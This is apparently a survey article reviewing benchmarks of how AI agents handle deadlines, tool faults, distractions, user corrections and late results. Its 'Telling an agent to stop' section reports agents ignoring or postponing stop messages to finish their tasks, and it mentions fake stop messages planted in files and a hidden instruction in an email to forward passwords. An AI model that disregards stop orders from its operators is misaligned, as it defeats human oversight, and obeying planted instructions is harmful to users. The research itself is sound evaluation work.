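| Thinking too long for the time available | 19.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash rechecks its Gomoku coordinates until its time runs out |
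| Acting when it should wait, or waiting when it should act | 13.0% | GPT-6 Astra sees a gap in the road and clear pavement beside it, waits one second and crashes |
| Missing a change in the situation | 9.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol closes bookings for a cancelled cruise, receives a screen showing that an update has reopened them, and moves on |

The 41% leaves out some failures in which time was decisive. Under the reviewer's instructions, a failure caused only by a slow server counts as an "incomplete trial", not as thinking too long. Incomplete trials account for another 20.6% and also include runs that hit other limits. Mistakes in operating the screen, such as clicking in the wrong place, account for 15.8%.

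Assigning one cause to each failure also requires judgment, because an agent that overlooks a change and then waits too long could fit two categories. The judge here was also one of the models being tested. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broader finding that agents have several different problems with time.

Three of the models have no adjustable reasoning effort. Thinking too long caused only 0.7% of their failures, but acting or waiting at the wrong time caused 26.1%. For the other models, these timing errors caused 12.7% of failures at low effort and 9.5% at high effort.

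Training may be part of the explanation. Most agents learn in environments that pause while they think, so they are never penalized for thinking longer. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Snake and Frogger that paused until it moved. When the games ran at high speed without pausing, the model lost at least 97% of its reward.

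### When the late answers are the best ones

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows why predictions of how an agent will do under a deadline can be badly wrong when they are based on separate measurements of how good its answers are and how often they arrive on time.

In one simulated laboratory, agents decide whether to accept or reject samples. If an answer is late, the system rejects the sample automatically. An answer therefore helps only if it arrives in time and is better than rejecting the sample.

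Suppose the average answer improves on rejection by 0.2 and half of the answers are on time. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 0.1 per decision. But suppose also that the model thinks longest about the cases where its answer matters most, so that on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35. Only the on-time half counts, and the real gain is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. If every answer is valid, the size of the error is:

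error = t × (1 − t) × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers)

where *t* is the share of answers that arrive on time. In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable.

In the experiment, the answers that would have gained the most from thinking tended to arrive late. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, once answering directly and once thinking first. When it thought first, its late answers would have gained about 0.25 on average, while its on-time answers gained about 0.05. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were the most valuable and would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time. Multiplying the average gain from thinking by the share of answers that arrived on time predicted that thinking would do about as well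 as answering directly, but it gained less than half as much.

In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the multiplication again overstated the benefit of thinking, though this time thinking didn't make results worse overall. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well with little thinking, the study detected neither a benefit from thinking nor an effect of the deadline. So the error depends on the model and the task, and the laboratory decisions were much simpler than phone errands.

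Anyone who reads Gaia2's splits separately runs the same risk. A model might solve 70% of ordinary errands and answer within the deadline 80% of the time, but that wouldn't mean it can do 56% of errands on time. If it thinks longest about the hard errands, the deadline will remove successes on errands that a faster model couldn't have solved at all. The only safe approach is to measure answers and timing together, as Gaia2's Time split does on its default clock.

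### Which clock is fair?

Wall-clock time is the closest measure of what a user experiences, but it depends on the servers as well as the model. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and gave it 45 seconds to answer each request. With eight simultaneous requests, 79.2% of its thinking answers were on time, but with 56, only 1.4% were. The model and the tasks were the same. The server produced three times as many tokens per second in total, which is an improvement by the usual measure, but each answer got a smaller share of the processor.

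A wall-clock score can therefore depend on how busy the provider was on the day of the test. This includes Gaia2 scores, because its clock leaves out failed requests but still counts delays from a crowded server. Recorded times can also differ between scripts that run the same task. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares two such scripts for an OSWorld task and finds a difference of at least 30 seconds, the length of Gaia2's whole tolerance window, because of a fixed pause built into the software.

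Counting tokens avoids these problems, and anyone can repeat the test later and get the same delays for the same answers. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used this method before Realtime-Bench did. However, the rankings can depend on how many tokens count as one second, and the tasks give no basis for choosing that number. At 64 tokens per second, Kimi K3 is fourth among the six models at low effort, 30 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, but at 128 the two are tied for first.

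The token clock also leaves out real differences in speed because it applies the same rate to every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash generated its 1,501 Gomoku tokens at about 120 per second, nearly twice the token clock's rate. The two streaming models, built to respond quickly to live input, rank lower on the token clock than on the wall clock. Tang and colleagues attribute their wall-clock advantage to efficient serving, which they think the token clock should remove. But a model can also be fast because its developers made it small or designed it for speed, and users who need quick reactions have good reason to value that.

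*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule in its simulated office: every turn takes 30 simulated seconds, regardless of the model or how long it thinks. Deadlines then test whether the agent does things in a sensible order, and a slow server can't make it late. However, the clock no longer discourages overthinking, because an agent that thinks for ten minutes and acts once uses less simulated time than one that takes two quick turns.

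The Gomoku move shows how far apart these rules are. This is what the same 1,501-token decision would cost under each of them:

| Clock | Simulated time |
|---|---|
| Paused | None |
| One second per action (an option in Gaia2's software) | 1 second |
| 128 tokens per second | 11.7 seconds |
| Wall clock | 12.5 seconds |
| 64 tokens per second | 23.5 seconds |
| Fixed cost per turn (CoworkerBench) | 30 seconds |
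| 32 tokens per second | 46.9 seconds |

The wall clock is the right one for deciding whether to deploy an agent, provided the test uses the servers and load the agent will face. A published wall-clock score is only a rough substitute for such a test, and it goes out of date when the provider changes its hardware. The token clock is better for comparing how well models budget their thinking, but only if the result holds at several token rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol at several rates, but Claude Opus 5 is 20 points ahead of Kimi K3 at 64 tokens per second and two points behind at 128.

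## How much do tool faults and distractions hurt?

An agent that thinks fast enough can still fail because a tool breaks or a stray message misleads it. Noise takes several forms, which call for different responses:

| Disturbance | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails at random | The cab app returns an error although the request was correct | Try again or find another way |
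| A tool's name or inputs change | The cab app renames its "pickup" field | Read the new description and adjust the call |
| An irrelevant event occurs | A spam email arrives | Ignore it |
| A decoy appears | Jo writes about lunch while the agent waits to hear about the cab | Read the message and keep waiting |

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) defines *interface drift* as changes that don't affect what a tool does, such as renamed inputs, outdated examples in its description, or similar tools added to the list.

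Tool faults and distractions differ from attacks, in which someone picks content to make the agent do something harmful, for example by sending an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords. Noise tests use disturbances that aren't designed to cause harm, so an agent could pass one and still be easy to attack. OSWorld-Noisy, a test in *ENVS* (2026), has rules to keep its noise distinct from an attack. It simulates a second person using the same computer, with 153 kinds of disturbance such as notifications, dialog boxes and resized windows. The simulated person may not type or click in windows they didn't open, or touch files that the grading depends on. Every disturbance must also be one the agent can recover from in a few actions.

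### Gaia2's Noise split

The Noise split reruns the Gaia2-mini scenarios with random tool errors, altered tool inputs and irrelevant messages. The original solutions still apply because the verifier ignores read actions. An agent may have to search the contacts three times before the tool works, but the correct solution is still to send the same message to the same person.

Froger and colleagues also varied how often tools failed and irrelevant events arrived, and tested Claude 4 Sonnet at each level. The counts below were calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with a single run per level.

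| Noise level | Score | Scenarios solved, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 50 |
| Low | 35.0% | 56 |
| Medium (used in the Noise split) | 23.8% | 38 |
| High | 8.1% | 13 |

The rise at low noise comes from six scenarios. Two single runs of 160 scenarios can differ by up to roughly ten points through luck alone, so the rise is no evidence that a little noise helps, and it doesn't rule out slight harm. The drop of 12 scenarios from no noise to medium noise could also be luck if you compare only those two runs. A list of which scenarios changed from pass to fail would allow a sharper test. The fall to 13 passed scenarios at high noise is much too large to be chance.

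A Noise score is hard to interpret without a score on the same scenarios run without noise. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2% of the Gaia2-mini scenarios without noise and scored 27.7% on Noise in the main results, a loss of 3.5 points. The loss is 7.5 points if one instead uses the medium-noise run from the same Gaia2-mini test. Claude's Noise score in the main results is also about ten points below its 37.6% average on the five ordinary splits, but the rest of that gap comes from the choice of scenarios or from chance.

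GPT-5 (high) has a similar gap, scoring 35.4% on Noise and averaging 48% on the ordinary splits. Without a matched score, we can't tell how much of it noise caused. GPT-5 (high) also solved no Time scenarios even without noise, so noise could not lower its score on those.

### Visible errors and corrupted outputs

ToolMaze, a benchmark with matched runs for every task, gives a clearer picture of newer models. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of these four:

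- **Temporary error.** The first call returns a message such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". A second call works.
- **Permanent error.** Every call returns a message such as "Tool Not Found". The agent has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the problem.
- **Temporary corruption.** The first call returns wrong data in the right format, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather when the agent asked for Beijing's. A second call returns the right data.
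- **Permanent corruption.** Every call to the tool returns wrong data.

The wrong data is meant to be detectable by common sense, and every model gets the same faulty response. The team tested each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned that tools might fail and explained what to do. These are the success rates for three of the nine models, in percent:

| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary corruption | Permanent corruption |
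|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 70 | 68 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warned | | 71 | 47 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |

Claude lost 28 points to an error that it could have fixed by repeating the call. With the warning, it lost almost nothing, so it evidently could recover but often didn't. DeepSeek hardly needed the warning for this kind of error.

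The scores for permanent faults are harder to interpret. A quarter of the tasks offer no alternative tool, so the agent can succeed only by stopping, but the standard prompt tells it to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention stopping. The warning tells it to stop if a step is impossible. On the tasks with no alternative tool, Gemini's success rate with permanent errors was 9% under the standard prompt and 60% under the warning, so much of the apparent weakness came from the instructions.

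Across all nine models, warned agents recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only about 28% of temporarily corrupted outputs, even though repeating the call would have fixed either. The agents had trouble noticing the corruption, and real corruption would often be harder to spot than a negative price.

Zhu and colleagues also report that complex tasks cause agents to get stuck in futile retries. This does happen to some agents, but the team's measure of wasted effort can't show how often, because it counts a failed run as a total waste whether the agent retried 20 times or gave up after one call. In one published case, the agent failed because it didn't retry at all.

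Larger models completed more tasks, but their ability to recover improved much less. Among the six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on fault-free tasks and 4.9 points on recovery. Six models from different developers are only weak evidence of a general law.

A software flaw may also have affected ToolMaze's scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused the benchmark and found that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record. The model then continued as if all the calls had run. Since this could happen with or without a fault, it probably distorts the absolute scores more than the drops under faults.

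### Which faults do the most harm?

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to existing benchmarks and tested 24 models, with four runs per task. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 81% of tasks without noise, 72% when the user's messages were muddled and 61% when the tools were faulty. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with thinking on, fell from 73% to 65% with muddled messages and 57% with faulty tools. Across all the tests, the models solved about a fifth fewer tasks with noise than without it.

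These drops are closer to a worst case than to what you would see in ordinary use. The kinds of noise came from records of real conversations, but a language model wrote each instance, and the team tuned that model's instructions to make the noise hurt a strong agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable.

Failed tool calls did the most harm in AgentNoiseBench, while missing or unnecessary information did less. In ToolMaze, temporary errors did the least harm and corrupted data did the most. The two results may be compatible, because a failed call does little harm if a retry works but a lot if the agent never gets the information. How long a fault lasts and whether another tool can do the job may matter as much as the type of fault.

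*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes changed tools in its benchmark, ToolBench-X. Each of the 1,106 tasks has a fault and at least one way around it. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of tasks correctly when a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format, such as with units added. It answered 52% correctly when a tool no longer matched its documentation, for example because a field had a new name, and 36% when tools timed out or crashed. We can't tell from these scores alone how much each fault lowered accuracy, because the tasks also differ between fault types. But the scores suggest that agents cope fairly well with a change of format as long as the value is correct.

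### Why agents accept bad information

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from a web search, a code-running tool or a second language model. On average, the agents adopted corrupted results from each tool more than a third of the time, and those from web search 68.0% of the time. They often gave up answers they had got right without tools.

In some runs, the agent's written reasoning questioned the result or even stated the right answer. In a similar case in ToolMaze, an agent recognised that a tool's data was corrupt but carried on to the next step. An agent therefore has to change what it does next as well as notice the fault. Asking the agents to verify results made them adopt fewer corrupted ones, with little loss of accuracy when the tools worked.

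It is unclear whether more reasoning makes this worse. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models generally lost a larger share of their score to noise, and sometimes treated the noise as an important clue and built an elaborate but wrong argument around it. But in their results for tool faults on tau2-bench, six of the eight models tested both with and without thinking lost a smaller share of their successes with thinking on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 22% with thinking and 32% without. Reasoning can lead a model to make excuses for bad data, but it can also help the model notice the problem.

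The timing of a fault matters too. Most models in AgentNoiseBench did worst when the noise came in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left by the end, but in the middle they act confidently on whatever information they have gathered. They didn't test this explanation directly.

### Distracting screens

Agents that work by looking at a screen face other kinds of noise. A pop-up may cover the button they need, or a page may load late. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, created 42 such disturbances and tested agents on 207 tasks, 172 on websites and 35 on phones, with and without noise. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts. These four agents all used GPT-5.5:

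| Agent | Tasks | Solved without noise | Solved with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3% | 17.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 40.0% | 8.6% |

The two phone agents each solved 14 tasks on clean screens, but with noise one solved nine and the other only three. Both use the same model, so the difference probably comes from their scaffolds, though 35 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. An agent's score on clean screens evidently doesn't predict well how it will handle on-screen interruptions.

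Timing disturbances, such as delays and incoming calls, cut successes by 35.3%, while changes in appearance cut them by 16.0%. On the phone, no task succeeded when a call came in or a notification banner appeared, though each of these affected only a few tasks. The limit of ten steps per run may explain part of the loss, because closing a pop-up uses a step. In a trial on a sample of the tasks, people finished within the limit despite the noise.

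Noise also made the agents less safe. For each task, annotators listed actions and consequences that would count as unsafe. Claude Computer Use, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them in 98.6% of runs on clean screens and 78.6% on noisy ones. AppAgent's rate fell from 100% to 54.3%. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would not measure this drop, though an unsafe click that the user can't undo matters more than a simple failure.

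Wu and colleagues also found that agents took very different routes with and without noise, even when they succeeded both times. On average, turning one route into the other took edits amounting to 81% of the original route's length. Noise can't explain all of this difference, because an agent rarely takes exactly the same route twice even on a clean screen.

### Decoys and clutter

Gaia2's scenarios include decoys from the start, so there is no matched baseline for measuring their effect. RealGUINoise comes closer to measuring it, finding that misleading or contradictory content reduced successes by 26.7%, more than changes in appearance did. Like Gaia2's decoys, this content tests whether an agent checks what something means before acting on it.

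*PlanBench-XL* (2026) adds 925 decoy tools to a set of 185 working ones. Each decoy resembles a working tool and takes the same inputs, but its description gives the reason it is unavailable or unreliable. An agent can avoid the decoys by reading the descriptions, but if it picks the first plausible name, it may get an error or a value from the wrong field.

Irrelevant material can do harm even if the agent never acts on it, because it adds to the text the model has to read. *LOCA-bench* (2026) kept its tasks the same while adding more and more data to the environment, and most models' success rates fell sharply. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models did worse when the answer lay in dense tool output, even when the total amount of text was the same, so length is not the only cause.

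A small amount of misleading text can cause most of the drop in performance. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), models had to find information in long texts containing *hard distractors*, passages that resemble what the model is looking for. Performance fell steeply as the share of hard distractors in the surrounding text rose from zero to 10%, and adding more made little further difference. On Gaia2, by contrast, low noise did not measurably harm Claude's performance, and most of the harm came at high noise. This is probably because Gaia2's random events look nothing like the information the agent is waiting for. Removing half the spam from an agent's inbox may therefore help, but removing half the messages that resemble the one it needs may make very little difference.

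## What happens when the user changes the request midway?

An agent can safely ignore spam, but a correction from the user should change its plan. Users often correct agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts.

InterruptBench, which Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tests web agents on such changes. It starts from the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a human-checked selection from WebArena. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways so that part of the request arrives late:

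- **Addition.** The opening request leaves out a detail, and the user supplies it later.
- **Revision.** The opening request contains a mistake, and the user corrects it.
- **Retraction.** The opening request has an extra condition, and the user drops it.

The opening request and the later message together always mean the same as the original task, so the original answer key still applies. The right answer must also be different without the later message. Zou and colleagues checked this by hand.

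In each test, the agent first works on the opening request to the end, and the program counts its actions. The program then replays the first 60% of those actions and inserts the user's message. For example, if the first run took ten actions, the message arrives after the sixth. The agent continues from there, with its work so far still in place, and passes if the result satisfies the final request.

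### How much do agents use the new information?

The main measure is a success curve:

SR(k) = tasks solved within k actions after the message / all tasks

For additions, Opus reaches about 50% at k = 10 and 55% at k = 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from about 40% to 44%. The curves for revisions and retractions also flatten after about ten actions, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then rarely adapts later.

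The table gives the final success rates, in percent, calculated from the paper's task counts. Each cell shows the score without the message, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
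| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Opus solved 91 of the 165 addition tasks with the message and 22 without it. This shows that Opus used the message, but not whether the interruption did any harm, because without the message it never had the information it needed. An agent badly confused by interruptions could still score much higher with the message than without it.

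The paper doesn't measure how much the interruptions hurt performance, because it has no control in which the agent gets the complete request from the start. The complete requests already exist as the original WebArena-Lite tasks. Opus failed 74 addition tasks despite getting the message, but it might have failed many of them even with the complete request from the start.

The retraction scores also raise doubt about whether the tasks require every message, since an agent that never receives a necessary message should almost always fail. Opus satisfied the final request in 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without learning that the user had dropped a condition. Either Opus ignored the condition or the condition made no difference to the answer.

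### Costs, broken tasks and repeated changes

When the user's message added to the request, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but every model wrote more. Haiku's output rose by 1,699 tokens per task (44%) and Opus's by 138 (8%). For most models, the increase was larger on tasks they failed both with and without the message, reaching 2,624 tokens for Haiku.

On revisions and retractions, Opus took fewer actions and wrote less when the user's message came than when it didn't. Without the correction, an agent may keep looking for something that doesn't exist, so the difference doesn't mean that interruptions save work.

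Without the message, the six models together solved addition tasks 105 times, and in 20 of those cases the same model failed the same task with the message. Zou and colleagues call these cases rare because each model had only one to five among 165 tasks, but the models had solved few of those tasks without the message. Some of the 20 failures may be bad luck on a second attempt. Sonnet failed in its four cases despite taking about 22 more actions on average.

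Zou and colleagues also split each request into an opening and up to three later messages, mixing the three kinds of change. Opus solved 5% of tasks with no later messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The rate rose because the agent lacks part of the request until the third message arrives, not because interruptions make it better.

After that message, the final request is the same as in the single-message tests, so comparing the scores gives a rough idea of how much performance drops when a request arrives in pieces. Opus solved 42% this way, compared with 52% to 55% when only one part came late. DeepSeek solved 21%, compared with 26% to 30%, while Haiku and Sonnet did about as well either way. Zou and colleagues suggest that the third message interfered with what DeepSeek had already taken in, because its score fell from the second message to the third, but only by one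 task.

They also moved the message to points 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the original run, and concluded that strong models do better with late messages and weaker ones do worse. Opus's score rose from 47% at the earliest point to 57% at the latest. But the evidence for the weaker models is poor, because Haiku's published scores at three of the four points match DeepSeek's on every website, which is almost certainly a copying error.

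### What does the interruption itself cost?

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models 24 tasks, such as rebooking a train journey or matching invoices to orders. Each model tried every task twice. In one run, it received outdated information and then a correction, such as a conference moving by a day. In the control run, which InterruptBench lacks, it had the final information from the start.

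The models solved 129 of 360 attempts when they had the final information from the start, and 97 when it came as a correction midway. Between the two conditions, 52 successes became failures and 20 failures became successes. With one run each, some of these changes are luck, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The net loss of 32, about a quarter of the original successes, is therefore a better estimate of the harm than 52. The two strongest models each solved 22 tasks without the correction. With it, one solved 18 and the other 20.

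This is a fairly easy kind of interruption. In most tasks, the correction comes when the agent first looks at the outdated information, so the agent rarely has to undo anything, and a notice explains what has changed. Later corrections did not seem to do more harm. The three software tasks, where the correction comes after the agent has started editing, had seven gains and one loss.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found losses in commercial products too. It tested five voice agents that can listen while speaking. In 20 scenarios, the user makes five requests and then, while the tools are still running, adds a sixth, withdraws one or asks to hear one result first.

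| What the user does | All required results reported, average of five agents |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 80% |
| Withdraws a request | 74% |
| Asks for one result first | 68% |
| Adds a request | 59% |

Part of the drop after an addition comes from the extra work, since the agent has to report six results instead of five. After a withdrawal, the agent has only four to report, so extra work can't explain that drop. However, the difference is six cases in a hundred, which could be chance.

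### How agents go wrong after a change

EchoChain, a benchmark of interrupted voice conversations, has names for three common mistakes. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe them in *EchoChain*:

- **Contextual inertia.** The agent acknowledges the change but carries on as before. Told that the user wants to avoid caffeine, it still recommends a drink that contains it.
- **Interruption amnesia.** The agent forgets an earlier instruction, such as to give every time in two time zones.
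- **Objective displacement.** The agent deals with the new request and abandons the original one.

In a sample of 48 conversations, Modi and colleagues counted 92 failures with the interruptions and 55 without them. Selection bias may explain some of the gap, because the benchmark consists of conversations in which an interrupted model had already failed.

The same mistakes occur in other tests. In one InterruptBench task, the user asks for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's search form and reports the times for the wrong route. When a request changes, the agent needs to update any old input on the website as well as its plan.

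When users added a request, each of the voice agents reported the added result in at least 75% of cases, but reported all six results in only 50% to 75%. This fits objective displacement, and questions had a similar effect. When a user interrupted a spoken report with a question, every agent answered it, but the agents resumed the report only 49% of the time, compared with 74% when the user asked for a pause. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies a related problem in navigation, where an agent must carry out an inserted task before returning to its original one.

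An agent can therefore respond well to the latest message and still fail the user, which makes the headline result of *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) easy to misread. *AgentChangeBench* contains 315 new or adapted customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer moves through a list of goals, such as unlocking a bank card and then disputing a payment. It measures how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge each new goal, call a relevant tool and achieve the goal.

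An agent counts as having recovered from one of these shifts if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer to a human, even if it achieves nothing. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Claude had a higher task score than GPT-4o, though, at 69.9% against 59.5% on a scale that gives partial credit.

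The shifts are also milder than a change of mind. The customer often announces them, and may wait until the agent has helped with the first goal or asked whether there is anything else. Many of these customers add a second request rather than change the first, so the agent has no old plan to discard.

### Interrupting a thought

In all the agent tests with text messages, the agent learns of the change between actions. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, instead interrupted models while they were reasoning. They gave several open models mathematics and programming problems, stopped their reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and inserted one of three things.

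The first was an order to answer at once. Accuracy was generally lower the earlier the order came. On hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, for example in the comments of a program, which made some answers up to ten times longer. Because of this *reasoning leakage*, as Wu and colleagues call it, a user who cuts a model short may not get an answer much sooner.

A request to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.

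Corrections to the problem caused the largest losses, lowering accuracy by up to 60% when they came late. Here the comparison with uninterrupted runs does measure harm, because the corrected problem is equivalent to the original, which the models had also solved without interruption. Most of the errors came from *self-doubt*. In one programming problem, the correction raised the lowest possible score from 0 to 1, and the model kept going back to the original wording to decide which version was right, even though the system prompt had told it to expect corrections.

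The method may partly explain that doubt. The correction appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. Models did better when it came as an ordinary user message, and better still when Wu and colleagues followed it with a sentence, in the model's voice, confirming that it came from the user. That sentence removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming.

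The models tested were mostly small and are now more than a year old. Companies don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning of their commercial models, so Wu and colleagues could only approximate the test on one such model.

### Telling an agent to stop

Sometimes the user or operator wants the agent to drop the task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests of how agents respond. They took recorded coding sessions, inserted one of six stop messages at ten points, and had seven models continue. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the message came from its operator.

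Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1%.

Some agents thought the message looked suspicious. Others put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done, in some cases after confirming the signature. One message told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

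Agents complied much less often when they couldn't check who had sent the message. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5% and Fable's rose from zero to 23%. But this caution also helps agents resist fake stop messages. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 of these in files and query results, where an agent should ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed real messages, stopped for 26, while Fable stopped for one and Qwen for none.

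An agent may also notice a stop message and carry on anyway. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents check a server's health and told them to stop after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 runs. They acknowledged the message every time it came in the conversation, but never when it came in a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. All three are old models, and the task only involved reading data, so carrying on did no damage.

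The reliable method was to have the scaffold end the run when the message arrived, rather than leave the decision to the model. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the agents decided whether to stop. A forced stop can still leave a job half done. If it comes after the agent has cancelled an old booking but before it has made the new one, the user has no booking.

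## What happens when news and results arrive during the work?

Users usually tell the agent when they change their request, but other news seldom comes with instructions. When a friend replies, a driver cancels or another agent finishes its share of a job, the agent has to work out whether its plan will still work.

Gaia2's Adaptability split tests a simple case, in which the news follows from something the agent did. For example, the agent writes to a friend and gets a reply, or books a ride that is then cancelled. In 2025, the best agent that Froger and colleagues tested solved 42.1% of these scenarios.

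That score doesn't measure adaptation alone, because the news arrives only if the agent passes the first turn. An agent that enters the wrong time for the first viewing fails before Kaida can suggest another. If an agent got each of the two parts right 65% of the time, it would score about 42% overall, even though it was no worse at adapting than at ordinary errands. So a low score is only weak evidence that news confuses agents.

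### Doing one thing while another runs

In the Adaptability scenarios, the agent has no other work while it waits for news. Many real jobs overlap, though, and *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested this early on in a simulated kitchen. In 100 tasks, the ingredients came ready cooked and the agent only had to cut and assemble them. In another 100, some steps took time, so a good cook would cut the lettuce while the patty cooked. GPT-4o solved 47% of the first set and 11% of the second.

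The second set was also harder in other ways, with tasks averaging 43 steps compared with 30 in the first. The fairest comparison is between the three simplest recipes in each set, which differ by one ingredient that needs cooking. GPT-4o succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts without that ingredient and 9 of 30 with it, though the ingredient also added about a dozen steps.

Most of the failures had little to do with timing. In just over half of the failures in the second set, the agent broke the rule that a stove, fryer or cutting board holds one item at a time. The order of work may still have mattered, since the agent succeeded 16% of the time when it gave priority to the slow steps and 6% when it didn't. That difference is uncertain because there were only 11 successes.

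In a simple scaffold, the agent can't do anything else until a slow tool finishes. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a scaffold that immediately returns a note that the work is still running, then delivers the result when it is ready. The result should go only to the run that started the work, so that it can't appear in an unrelated conversation.

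When tool results arrive late, the model has to remember what it is waiting for. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once and delayed the tool results. The best model, GPT-4.1, got every task in the set right 38% of the time. A common mistake was to continue with a task before the result it depended on had come back.

The 38% makes handling several tasks at once look harder than it was. GPT-4.1 got 67% of the individual tasks right. If errors were independent, it would get two out of two right 45% of the time and three out of three 30% of the time, so 38% is about what one would expect. The delays may have lowered the 67% itself, since Shi and colleagues report that models did worse with delayed results than with immediate ones.

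### When other agents report back

Results from other agents are harder to handle because the situation may have changed since those agents started. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. A main agent assigns parts of a job to *subagents*, which run the same model in separate workspaces, and keeps working until they report.

In one software repair, subagent A reports that the tests pass. Subagent B's cleanup then changes the code, so A's report no longer applies to the current version. The main agent has to notice this without being told, adapt its repair to the new code and rerun the affected tests, while keeping the server setup that subagent C has finished.

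The benchmark has 200 tasks adapted from five other benchmarks, including 40 from Gaia2. It has 25 tasks for each of eight situations, such as late but authoritative results, stale reports, duplicates and failed subagents.

A *controller* program holds each subagent's result until the main agent reaches a chosen point, such as receiving another report or creating a particular file. Without this control, the same result could arrive early in one run and late in the next. The controller releases at most one result at a time, then by default allows the main agent up to four responses before releasing the next. If the main agent hasn't reached the chosen point after a maximum wait, the controller releases the result anyway.

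A test can tie the arrival of news and results to the agent's progress instead of the clock, much as Gaia2's event graph does. This makes runs easier to compare, but the results may arrive in a tidier order than they would in practice.

### Grading the response to one event

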